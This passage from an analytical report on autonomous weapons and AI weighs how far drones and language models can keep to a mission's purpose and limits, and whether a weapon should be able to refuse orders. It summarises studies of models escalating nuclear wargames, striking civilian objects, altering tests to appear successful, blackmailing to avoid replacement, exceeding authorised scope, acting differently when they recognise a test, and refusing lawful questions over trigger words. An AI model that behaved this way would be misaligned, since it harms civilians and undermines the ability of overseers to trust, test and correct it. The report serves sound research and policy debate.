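With full mission autonomy, the system receives a broad goal and works out its own plan. Several companies are developing aircraft of this kind, such as Boeing's Ghost Bat, mostly to fly as "wingmen" under a human pilot's direction. The pilot can supply the purpose, but can give each aircraft less attention as the group grows.

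A drone that coordinates with others in a swarm may also need information about what they have done. Suppose a commander allows a swarm of 20 drones to destroy five vehicles. If the drones lose contact, none can determine whether the swarm has reached the limit, and they might destroy 20 vehicles. The commander could instead permit only five of the drones to attack, once each. That would keep the limit without communication, but the swarm would be less adaptable.

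Wood and colleagues set aside the circumstances in which each system operates. Yet the same drone needs much more context in a city than over open water, so the type of system does not settle how much reasoning it needs. The following table compares four jobs by what each requires:

| Job | Context needed | Who can supply it | Can people fix it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting missiles | Object's path and identity, positions of friendly aircraft | Air-defence crew and airspace controllers | Mostly, but friendly positions need live updates |
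| Loitering munition hunting warships at sea | Type of ship, neutral traffic, surrender, changes to the plan | Naval staff before launch, and by radio afterwards | Largely, if the area is small and the search is short |
| Drone attacking in a city | Who is fighting, who is nearby, why the target matters now | Operator with live video and staff who know the plan | Only for a confirmed target and a very short flight |
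| Planning a campaign | War aims, political limits, enemy reactions, combined effect of all strikes | Commanders, lawyers and political leaders | No, because each result can change the plan |

Planning a campaign needs the most context, but planners usually have hours or days to ask questions. Missile defence may allow only seconds but needs little knowledge of the wider plan. People can therefore supply most of the purpose in both cases. However, Watts notes that air-defence operators have sometimes lost track of how their system makes targeting decisions.

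The drone in a city is the hard case because it needs a lot of context and may have to act within seconds. Narrow software may be enough if a good link connects the drone to an attentive operator. Without such a link, the commander can shorten the flight, restrict the drone to a target that someone has just confirmed, or use a different weapon. If the commander does none of these, the drone itself would have to judge what is happening and whether the attack still makes sense.

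### What fits on a drone

Small drones have little capacity to run the software that might make such judgements. *“AI Ethics” Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*, an article in the opinion magazine Current Affairs, points out that a drone with enough energy for about 30 minutes of flight can spare little of it for computing. A large vision model could find every head in a clear video of a busy street, but a version small enough for a drone might be unusable on poor footage.

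A hypothetical drone with a 100 watt-hour battery that uses 200 watts to fly can stay in the air for 30 minutes. A 20-watt computer would cut this to about 27 minutes, and a 200-watt computer would cut it to 15, before allowing for the extra weight. McIntosh's soldiers train on a drone that costs $740, according to Defense One, so adding a $370 computer would also raise the cost by half. A large unmanned aircraft could carry such a computer much more easily.

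Reasoning in words also takes time. Suppose a language model has 8 billion numerical settings that take up 4 gigabytes of memory, and the computer has to read all of them to produce each word or piece of a word. If it can read 100 gigabytes a second, it will produce at most 25 pieces a second, so an answer of 250 pieces will take at least ten seconds. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers almost 280 metres in ten seconds. A one-word answer would come much sooner, but language models often handle difficult problems better when they write out the steps.

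A force could run the large model at headquarters, where power is plentiful, but the drone would then depend on a radio link. Current Affairs describes how Ukraine dealt with this dependence in June 2025, when it smuggled more than 100 drones into Russia to attack bombers parked at military bases. Remote pilots mostly controlled the drones, and an on-board targeting system could take over if a drone lost its connection. It is unclear how often that happened. The on-board system needed little understanding of the mission, because a parked bomber is easy to recognise and would be worth destroying under almost any version of the plan.

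Many unmanned aircraft follow a simple rule when they lose their control link. They may circle or climb to recover the signal, return to base, or fly to a safe area. The UK Ministry of Defence required an assured procedure of this kind for all its armed remotely piloted aircraft. None of these responses requires general reasoning. A force needs more than such a rule only if it wants the aircraft to continue its mission where the situation may have changed.

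Testers would then have to decide whether the aircraft's behaviour was good enough. In the 2017 guide, the Ministry expected predictability to fall as missions and their surroundings became more complex. A mission with ten decision points and four options at each has about a million possible paths (4¹⁰). At one simulation a minute, testing each path once would take almost two years. Some systems also behave differently when given the same input twice, so each path would need more than one trial.

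Testers could concentrate on outer limits, such as whether the aircraft ever left its area or attacked more targets than allowed, but a plan can stay within those limits and still not be sensible. If a program mistakes a lorry for a tank, a tester can find the error by checking a list of correct answers. To judge a plan, though, the tester needs to know what the commander was trying to achieve, and two experienced officers may disagree about whether the plan would achieve it.

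## Do general-purpose models keep to the purpose and limits of a mission?

A language model can explain why a bridge matters to a commander's plan, which no target profile can do. Armed forces have begun to use such models close to where targets are chosen. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Maven, which relied mainly on computer vision, has recently added frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) also reports that Claude was used in targeting during the Iran campaign.

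If broader understanding brings control, general-purpose models should stay within a mission's purpose and limits more reliably than a narrow weapon does. Researchers have tested parts of that claim, mostly by giving commercial models written scenarios. A military version may behave differently in a headquarters than the commercial models did in these tests.

### Nuclear crises with a deadline

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive.

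Payne, who works at King's College London, then ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the model whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident.

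At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever picked any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
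| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The third column from the right makes GPT-5.2 look more aggressive than it was. It reached all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen a lesser action that the accident rule raised to the maximum. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models, but with a deadline it used them in every game and won most. If its six wins had fallen at random among those twelve games, it would have lost all four open-ended games only about 3% of the time. The sample is small, and each deadline came with its own story, so Payne cannot fully separate their effects. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have made it look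 restrained, and real missions often have deadlines.

The games do not show that the models disobey. The rules allowed every action on the list, so a model that used a nuclear weapon did not break an order. The prompts also gave the leaders personalities, some of them unpredictable or tolerant of risk, and at least one scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A model that played such a leader aggressively was arguably following its instructions. No people played the same games for comparison.

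The models' written reasoning is more relevant to control. In one turn, Claude correctly noted that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, but it still escalated to a strategic nuclear threat. GPT-5.2, however, kept some limits under pressure. When it chose a nuclear campaign one turn before a deadline, it restricted the strikes to military targets in the disputed territory and avoided population centres. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's safety training set a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline could overcome, though he has no access to the details of that training.

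### Reciting the law and applying it

Results on tests of the law of war also depend on the task a model is given. The easiest task is to refuse an openly unlawful request, such as one for advice on targeting civilians. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi and colleagues, who put 322 such requests to eight models. Most models refused over 90% of them, and the best, including GPT-4o, refused over 98%.

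In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know the rules. They used language models to turn passages from American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics into 519 multiple-choice questions, which people then checked. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 tied for the highest average score, at 95.4%, and Mistral 7B, a small model, had the lowest, at 81.1%. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33%.

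One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct option restates the rules on proportionality and precaution, so a model can choose it without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which depends on the plan.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 played nations in 90 simulated multi-turn conflicts and chose their own targets. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per conflict, and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as the fighting went on. The average casualty value of their strikes, a score for simulated civilian deaths, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

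GPT-4o took part in all three tests. It refused nearly every openly unlawful request and tied for first place on the rules, yet it attacked civilian objects when it ran a simulated war. The most likely explanation is that a request for help in killing civilians is obviously unlawful, while a model given a list of possible targets has to work out which attacks would be unlawful. A model used for planning would mostly face the second kind of problem. Drinkall cautions that results for off-the-shelf models do not predict how systems adapted for military use would behave, and the three models are now old.

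### A hospital in the scenario

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on harder material. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked the models what to do. The scenarios included human shields, cultural sites, and military objectives next to protected buildings. Military lawyers wrote checklists for judging the answers, and three language models used the checklists to grade them.

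Claude Opus 4.6 gave a lawful recommendation 92.0% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. Three small models that could run on a laptop did so between 31.0% and 38.5% of the time. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protected them. The large models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when several objectives competed.

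The 92% score is for a single decision, and a plan contains many. If a plan raises ten separate legal problems and the model handles each correctly 92% of the time, it will get all ten right in only 43% of plans. The true figure could be higher, because Li and colleagues chose scenarios that put the law in conflict with military success, and most decisions in a real campaign are easier.

Li and colleagues argue that the models broke the law mainly because they did not notice that it applied, since models that identified more of the legal constraints also obeyed more of them. A stronger model will tend to do better at both, which weakens the correlation as evidence, but their experiment with reasoning also supports their explanation. When five models worked through the problem in writing before answering, the share of their recommendations that were lawful rose by an average of 3.8 percentage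 points. Claude's reached 94.5%, which would raise the share of ten-problem plans without a violation from 43% to 57%. Li and colleagues also suggest instructing a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything, which would take very little effort, though they did not test that instruction on its own.

The refusals in these tests are a poor sign of legal judgement because they depended more on the subject and wording of a request than on the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios, more than twice as many as Claude, but complied with the law less often than Claude in those it answered. All three large commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region, where the violence was comparable. Johns and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused some lawful questions about weapons control,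 apparently because words like "engage" set off its safety filter.

The ranking of the top models deserves little trust. The three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested, and they came first, second and fourth. Using the lawyers' checklists, the judges agreed with human experts in 85% to 93% of a sample of 27 scenarios, so their errors could easily account for a gap of three or four points between two models. Li and colleagues also say they ran their tests in January and February 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. The gap between the large and small models is too wide for these problems to explain.

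That gap matters because a commander who wants a drone to grasp its mission's purpose might only be able to fit a small model on it. On a laptop with a 150-watt graphics processor, the small models took 27–31 seconds per decision. Compressing them to use less memory cut the time to 17–20 seconds, but lowered the share of lawful recommendations to between 7.5% and 14.5%.

### Missing and contradictory reports

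Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects that generative models are too inaccurate for a battlefield whose conditions are new to them. Her objection is about reliability. A model might represent a mission's purpose well and still give bad advice because the situation differs from anything in its training.

The WARBENCH experiment offers some support. Li and colleagues deleted sentences from the scenarios and scored the tactical quality of the answers from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with all the information, 0.74 with 40% of it missing, and 0.52 with 60% missing. Its score fell further, to 0.48, when they replaced 40% of the details with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible.

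The lower scores alone do not show that models cope worse than people, because nobody can plan well with most of the facts missing, and Li and colleagues did not give the damaged scenarios to human officers. The way the models failed is more worrying. They often relied on whatever information was left, such as a comparison of troop numbers, instead of becoming cautious or asking for clarification. When two reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other. If one report called a building a barracks and another called it a school, a competent staff officer would try to find out which was right.

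Claude also did better in conventional wars between states (0.93) than in "hybrid" conflicts that mix open and hidden fighting (0.75), and better in open country (0.94) than in towns (0.80). Li and colleagues suggest that the training data contain many well-documented wars between states. This fits Khlaaf's view, though fighting in towns and against hidden enemies is hard for soldiers too.

The main evidence against Khlaaf is that the large models did well when they had good information, and developers have since released stronger ones. She could reply that every scenario in the test came from a past war. Li and colleagues removed scenarios that models seemed to have memorised, but they could run their most rigorous check only on open models, so some of the commercial models' success may come from memory. Khlaaf's objection is strongest for a system that must act on the first reports from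 a new kind of fighting, and weakest for one that helps a staff search documents or check a plan over several hours.

### Measuring ethical readiness

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, wants a more systematic test. Its *ASIMOV* programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to measure how ethically difficult a future use of autonomy would be and how ready a given system is to handle it. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven research groups, each trying a different approach. No results from the programme appear to be public yet.

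Scoring difficulty and readiness separately is a good idea, because a commander needs to know how hard a task is and how well the system does on tasks of that difficulty. Suppose a system makes the right choice in 99 of 100 scenes with a tank in an empty desert, but in 60 of 100 with a tank beside an occupied house. Its average score of about 80% wouldn't show that difference.

The programme's call for proposals asks researchers for a "systematic decomposition of ethical autonomy values", meaning values broken down into parts that somebody can measure. A benchmark needs only a fair sample of cases on whose answers competent people agree, not the complete list of moral principles that John McDowell thought nobody could write. A driving test, similarly, does not list every situation on the road. But people disagree most about the hard cases, such as the girl with the goats, and a benchmark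 that left those out would miss much of what it was meant to measure.

To test whether a model follows the commander's intent, testers could describe the same bridge, houses and six civilians twice, changing only the route of the enemy column. A model that keeps to the purpose should recommend the strike in at most one of the two cases, and should call it off if news of the new route arrives midway. The legal tests above varied the rules, the evidence or the region, but none varied the purpose in this way, so they do not show whether a model that can explain the commander's intent will act on it when it changes.

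### The reason given in training

A stated purpose can also matter during training, before a model receives a mission. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which a user asked for help with a program and received code with hidden security flaws. The examples included no reason for the flaws. Afterwards, the model gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and sometimes asserted that AI should enslave people. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned in this way, compared with none of the original model's.

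Betley and colleagues then trained another copy on the same flawed code, but this time the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This copy largely stayed normal. Since the code was identical, the difference had to come from the reason given for the request. One plausible explanation is that the first model learned to act like someone who secretly harms people, while the second learned to act like someone who helps a teacher. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later reproduced the broad effect in much smaller models with other kinds of harmful training data, such as bad medical advice.

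CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI alignment and national security, describes a related finding by Anthropic. Models that learned to cheat on their training tests also became more inclined to sabotage and deception in other situations. When the developers told the models during training that this cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated but did not become more inclined to sabotage and deception elsewhere.

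The mechanism behind these results might also apply to military training. If so, a model trained on thousands of strikes with no explanation could develop a general tendency to harm people, and including the lawful purpose and legal review of each strike could prevent that. This would be a reason to include purpose in training even if the model's later job were narrow.

But extending the finding from insecure code to air strikes is an inference. Betley and colleagues studied a model's answers to questions, and nobody knows whether training on records of strikes would have the same effect as training on flawed code. CNAS notes that only limited research has examined whether military settings make misaligned behaviour more likely. The finding also applies only to models that learn from language. A homing torpedo has no concept of what sort of agent it is, so giving or withholding an explanation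 could not make it behave better or worse.

The educational reason worked because it appeared in the requests, and it would presumably have worked just as well if the class had not existed. Stating a purpose in training may therefore keep bad behaviour from spreading without making the purpose itself any better. If a government trained a model on unlawful strikes and attached false but respectable reasons, the model might behave well in conversation and still help with unlawful strikes.

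### Limits that a model can state

A model may also learn the wrong purpose from correct instructions. CNAS gives the example of a program trained to reach a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to go right. When researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it to the right-hand edge. The reward was correct, but the program could get it during training without distinguishing the coin from the edge.

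Military exercises could have the same flaw. If destroying the assigned bridge always helps in training, a model can do well without learning that the aim is to delay a column. Whether it has learned to destroy the bridge or to delay the column, it could behave identically until a column takes another route. This flaw is harder to catch in a language model than in the coin program, because the language model may correctly explain the aim when asked. That explanation is only weak evidence of what will drive its recommendations during a real mission.

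CNAS distinguishes such misalignment from ordinary unreliability. An unreliable targeting system improves as it becomes more capable, but one that has learned to attack the wrong things may become better at attacking them.

Models do not always follow written limits either. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered the tests in a programming task to make it look as if it had succeeded, even after being told not to. In 2026, capable agents went beyond their authorised scope in several tests. These were not military trials, and tests are meant to find such failures. A model of this kind can usually explain what it may and may not do, so breaking the limits need not mean that it misunderstood them.

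Some of the most alarming results come from artificial scenarios. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, models facing replacement discovered an executive's affair in a fictional company's email, and leading models regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the set-up unrealistic, and CNAS accepts that misbehaviour outside experiments has been milder. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later released more capable models that misbehaved less. More capable models are therefore not necessarily harder to control, although CNAS finds that safety work has not always kept up with new abilities.

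Keeping a model to its purpose and limits may be harder in war than in an office, because war produces situations unlike those in training and an enemy will try to produce more of them. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while armed forces need secrecy, deception of the enemy and the controlled use of force. A military model would have to deceive an enemy without deceiving its own commander. In Payne's games, Claude's actions often went further than its announcements once the crisis turned nuclear, but it made those announcements to an opponent, not to a commander. Military testers would have to find out whether a model that behaves this way toward an enemy would still be honest with its commander.

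CNAS warns that fiction about misbehaving AI seems to encourage misbehaviour in models trained on it. Stories in which a military AI turns on its operators are common, and the one about Colonel Hamilton's drone is all over the internet, although the drone never attacked anyone.

Testing has become less reliable because models increasingly recognise tests. In some of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for the previous model. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more. If a model broke its limits in 5% of real tasks but only 1% of tasks it recognised as tests, and it recognised 80% of tests, testers would measure a failure rate of 1.8%, about a third of the real one. A simulated war may be especially easy to recognise, since a model in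 a laboratory has probably never received a genuine order to attack.

CNAS therefore recommends exercises that assume the model is misaligned. A team would play the model, with the same access to email, code and data, and try to get past the safeguards and do harm. For a planning model, a team member might draft a strike plan that doesn't mention the hospital next to the target and see whether anyone at headquarters noticed. The exercise would test the people and software around the model, so its result would not depend on whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

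## Should a weapon be able to refuse an order?

If engineers connected a weapon to a model that can recognise an unlawful strike, the model could block the strike. That might save people the commander never meant to kill. But the weapon could then refuse a commander's order, which is one of the things people mean by losing control of a machine. Armies have long faced a similar problem with soldiers, because they want them to obey orders but refuse unlawful ones.

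### The rule for soldiers

*The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) explains that customary law gives every combatant a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order. "Manifestly" means that a person of ordinary understanding would see at once that the act was criminal, as with an order to shoot prisoners. A soldier who carries out such an order cannot use it as a defence, but one who disobeys a lawful order can go to prison, in Britain for up to ten years.

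The duty is narrow because most soldiers are not lawyers and could hardly do their jobs if they had to fully assess the legality of every order. In Australia, according to Walker-Munro's *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, soldiers may presume that an order is lawful unless it is clearly illegal. If an order is ambiguous, they must ask for clarification, and if nobody can clarify it, they must act within the law of armed conflict.

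Lawfare's *A Politically Neutral Military Is Not Always Obedient*, by an author who resigned from West Point, argues that military leaders may also be ethically obliged to refuse some extraordinary orders that are not patently illegal. The lawyer Joshua Braver, interviewed by WI Law in Action (2026), studies such orders as a matter of professional ethics. He thinks that citing an oath to the Constitution as a reason to disobey a lawful order is a paradox, or perhaps nonsense.

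Countries also differ on when a soldier should refuse an order. German practice requires orders to be compatible with human dignity and useful to the service, which gives soldiers more grounds for refusal than the American rule does. A military that wanted to program this duty into a weapon would therefore have to choose a version of it, and Grimal and Pollard expect each country's machines to follow its own version.

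### A drone out of contact

An August 2024 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* describes a drone that finds women and children near its target while it is out of contact. Suppose the drone holds fire. Whether this is disobedience depends on what the commander knew. If he did not know civilians were there and would have cancelled the attack, the drone has done what he wanted, and its ability to hold fire has closed part of the specification gap. If he expected civilians and ordered the attack anyway, the drone has overruled him.

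He may also have acted lawfully, if the attack was still proportionate. The drone's video would look the same in all these cases. As in the file-deletion version of the off-switch game, each side has information the other lacks. The drone has detected the children, and the commander knows what the attack is for.

Grimal and Pollard treat refusal as part of the duty of precaution. In their example, a ballistic missile reassesses its target shortly before impact, detects a hospital next to it, and withdraws or destroys itself. They compare the missile to a team on the ground that finds the situation very different from what headquarters expected. A machine that can make such checks, they argue, must also be able to refuse. They add that the law will sometimes require commanders to use such a machine where the alternative would harm more civilians, although a commander with only a few may save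 them for another attack.

This is persuasive for the missile, because whoever launched it presumably did not intend to hit a hospital. But Grimal and Pollard also want the machine to reject a lawful order if it finds that a human flaw such as revenge or self-preservation lay behind it. No army gives soldiers that right. An officer who hates the enemy can still order a lawful attack, and a private who refused for that reason would probably be court-martialled. It is also hard to see how software could reliably detect revenge from a set of coordinates. Their proposal is for future machines so capable that people might think they are conscious.

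They compare this kind of correction to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which lowers the nose when the pilot has raised it too far. They acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunction in such a system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet. The comparison therefore also illustrates the main objection to their proposal, that the machine may be the one making the mistake.

### One commander and ten million drones

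Refusal matters for a different reason if the commander is acting unlawfully. In March 2026, news sites reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had warned that soldiers can refuse illegal orders and AI weapons might not. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) does not name the interview, and gentic.news' *Anthropic CEO Warns of AI's Blind Obedience Problem in Military Applications* (2026), an AI-generated report, credits a post on X. The closest match to the reported warning is an interview about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A study guide to that interview, *Anthropic's CEO explains why he took on the Pentagon*, includes both the ten million drones and the point that soldiers would refuse truly unconscionable commands.

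Dario Amodei had already made the argument in February. Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026) quotes him telling Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that constitutional protections in the military depend on "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders". Reason's *Anthropic CEO Refuses Pentagon Demands To Remove Safeguards on Military AI* (2026) dates that interview to mid-February. On 27 February he raised the drone army again in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, saying the country needed a conversation about "who is holding the button and who can say no". He did not rule out such an army, since adversaries may build one.

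Suppose an officer orders 30 soldiers to fire on a peaceful crowd, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 30 obey is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Real soldiers influence one another, so the true figure could be much higher, but an officer planning a massacre cannot count on everyone to obey. Thirty drones with the same software will probably all fire or all hold fire, and the officer can find out which in advance by testing one.

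Building refusal into the drones would restore some protection, but someone has to decide what they refuse. Anthropic sets out the values it builds into its model, Claude, in a document called a constitution. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), Emil Michael, the US undersecretary of war, called the constitution a plot to "impose on Americans their corporate laws". Michael was attacking the company during a contract dispute, but his objection has some merit. Soldiers also bring values that the army didn't choose, but these come from millions of families, schools and churches. If one company's model ran the whole fleet, that company's view of a wrongful order would apply to every drone.

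Amodei accepts part of this. In a statement quoted by Reason, he acknowledged that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He told CBS News that in the long run a company and the Pentagon should not be settling such questions between themselves, and that Congress should act.

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes Amodei's main concern as too few "fingers on the button", which would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. A law could also restore the check by requiring 50 officers in separate commands to release the drones in small groups. Each officer could then refuse, and the drones would not have to judge anything. This would be too slow against a missile attack, but an attack on a crowd is never that urgent.

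### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a way of building refusal into a weapon. His "ethical governor" is a separate piece of software between the part of the weapon that proposes an attack and the part that fires. For a loitering weapon hunting radars, it might work like this:

1. The targeting software proposes an attack on an object that it has classified as a radar.
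2. The governor collects the facts its rules refer to, such as the object's position, the time, the expected civilian deaths and the distance to protected sites.
3. It compares these with a list of prohibitions. One might forbid any attack within 200 metres of a hospital. If a single prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack.
4. It then looks for an obligation, meaning an order that requires this attack. The order might cover radars inside a certain area until ten o'clock. If no order covers the attack, the governor blocks it even though nothing prohibits it.
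5. A named person can override the governor's decision, and then answers for the result.

The fourth step makes holding fire the default, so a weapon with the governor usually won't attack in a case its programmers forgot. A weapon that relied on prohibitions alone could attack anything they had forgotten to forbid.

The governor can check anything that programmers have turned into a fact and a threshold. Someone first has to supply the map of hospitals, decide that "near" means 200 metres, set the limit on civilian deaths, and choose how confident the software must be that the object is a radar. If the weapon has no record of the hospital, the governor will let the attack go ahead, as it presumably would have with the school in Minab.

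Arkin's design would also approve the attack on the bridge after the enemy column had taken another route, because the order to destroy the bridge would still be on the list of obligations and no prohibition would refer to the column. The design catches attacks that break the commander's rules, but it doesn't check whether those rules are out of date.

A governor of this kind is much easier to test than a model with general legal judgement, because testers can check its rules one at a time. It can also restrain targeting software that nobody fully understands. But it relies on that software, or on separate sensors, to detect what is there. If the governor and the targeting software use the same camera and the camera misses a child, neither will take the child into account.

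### Obey, hold fire or judge the law

The simplest design is full obedience. Once a person with authority orders an attack, the weapon carries it out unless a person stops it. This design is the closest to what the Pentagon asked for in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in a memo to use only models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The memo covered lawful uses, so it did not require machines to carry out crimes. But if a weapon cannot refuse any order, only people can keep its orders lawful.

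A second design lets the weapon hold fire but never attack on its own initiative. Arkin's governor could enforce this, and so could a more capable model whose only output was a veto.

The third gives the weapon wider legal judgement. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and others propose building AI agents that obey a broad set of laws even when their users order them not to. They are worried about "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law out of loyalty to their users. Their proposal covers AI agents in general, but it would apply most directly to a model that plans strikes or directs other weapons. Such a model might refuse an order to leave no survivors, even if each strike in the plan had passed a check for nearby civilians.

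The designs give different results in four cases:

| Case | Full obedience | May only hold fire | Wider legal judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family arrives beside the target and the link is down | Attacks | Holds fire | Weighs the harm, and may do either |
| The enemy puts child-sized dummies beside a missile launcher | Attacks | Holds fire, and the launcher survives | Holds fire unless it detects the trick |
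| The software mistakes an incoming missile for an airliner | Fires if the crew orders it to | Holds fire, and the missile gets through | Holds fire unless other evidence corrects it |
| The commander orders an attack on a peaceful crowd | Attacks | Holds fire if a rule covers crowds | Refuses, and may refuse to help plan it |

The third design looks best if the model is good at law, but Li and colleagues found that the large commercial models' refusals depended partly on the region a scenario came from. A weapon with this inconsistency would refuse too often in some wars and too rarely in others. Enemies could also exploit the model's legal reasoning by feeding it false reports of a ceasefire or forged surrender messages.

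Limiting the model's refusals to manifestly unlawful orders, as the law does for soldiers, would help. The model would refuse to fire on prisoners but leave disputed questions of proportionality to people. The limit would also remove much of the model's advantage over the simple governor, since programmers can write rules for many of the obvious crimes. The model would still have an advantage when an obvious crime takes an unfamiliar form that a person would recognise but the rules don't cover.

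None of the three protects against a commander who controls the software. If he can override the governor, it delays him by a few seconds and records his name. If he can replace the model, he can install one that obeys. Machine refusal therefore protects much better against mistakes than against a commander determined to commit a crime, unless a second person outside his command has to approve any override or change to the software.

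### When holding fire kills

Allowing a weapon to disobey only by holding fire seems to avoid most of the dilemma. The weapon can never start an attack that nobody ordered, and if it refuses to fire, the commander is no worse off than if it had broken down. Commanders already plan for missiles that fail to launch.

How much a commander loses by letting a weapon refuse orders depends on how often it refuses wrongly. Suppose he orders 1,000 attacks, and would have cancelled 20 of them had he known civilians were present. The weapon's software detects 90% of these cases, but also wrongly blocks 5% of the other 980 attacks. It then refuses 67 times, 18 of them correctly and 49 by mistake. If a person can review each refusal, he will find that nearly three in four are wrong. He may well start to override them without looking, and the 18 attacks that were rightly blocked would then go ahead too.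 If the communications link is down, nobody can override the weapon, and all 67 refusals stand.

Without overrides, the arrangement does more good than harm as long as a false refusal does less harm, on average, than about 37% of the harm of a wrongful attack (18 divided by 49). A false refusal to attack a supply depot easily meets that condition, because the force can attack the next day. But an enemy could raise the number of false refusals from 49 to about 515 by putting convincing dummies beside half of the 980 lawful targets. He could also use real civilians, which is illegal, but the attacker must generally still take them into account.

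Holding fire is far more dangerous when the weapon is protecting someone. An interceptor that wrongly holds fire lets a missile hit a ship or a block of flats, and there is no second attempt. A second interceptor with the same software could well misidentify the same missile. The crew of a Patriot battery would want to be able to override the software at once, even though a correct refusal to fire would have saved the British Tornado in 2003.

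A weapon already in flight cannot refuse an order by doing nothing. The missile that Grimal and Pollard describe can destroy itself before it reaches the hospital, but its wreckage and any unburnt fuel could land on a street that the original attack would have spared. In the last seconds of flight, the software would have to compare the harm from the attack with the harm from the debris. Engineers could partly avoid this problem by programming an empty crash site into the missile before launch, if one is within reach.

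Commanders can give a weapon more freedom to hold fire when the attack can wait. For air defence, they might allow a refusal only if the crew can override it within a second or two, and for an attack on a depot, they might let every refusal stand until the next day. Neither rule suits a tank that is shelling a hospital from beside an occupied house, because civilians are in danger whether or not the weapon fires.

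## What do governments and AI developers now require?

American policy relies on people to decide beforehand whether to send a weapon where it might encounter a tank shelling a hospital from beside an occupied house, rather than on the weapon to work out what to do about the tank. The main text is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* explained in 2016 that the directive had become de facto national policy because no statute governed such weapons.

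The 2012 version was largely about accidents. It aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", whether from coding errors, lost communications or enemy hacking, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision did not radically change the policy and considered it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

### "Appropriate" judgment

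The directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in 2018 that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a weapon. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to steer it or approve each shot.

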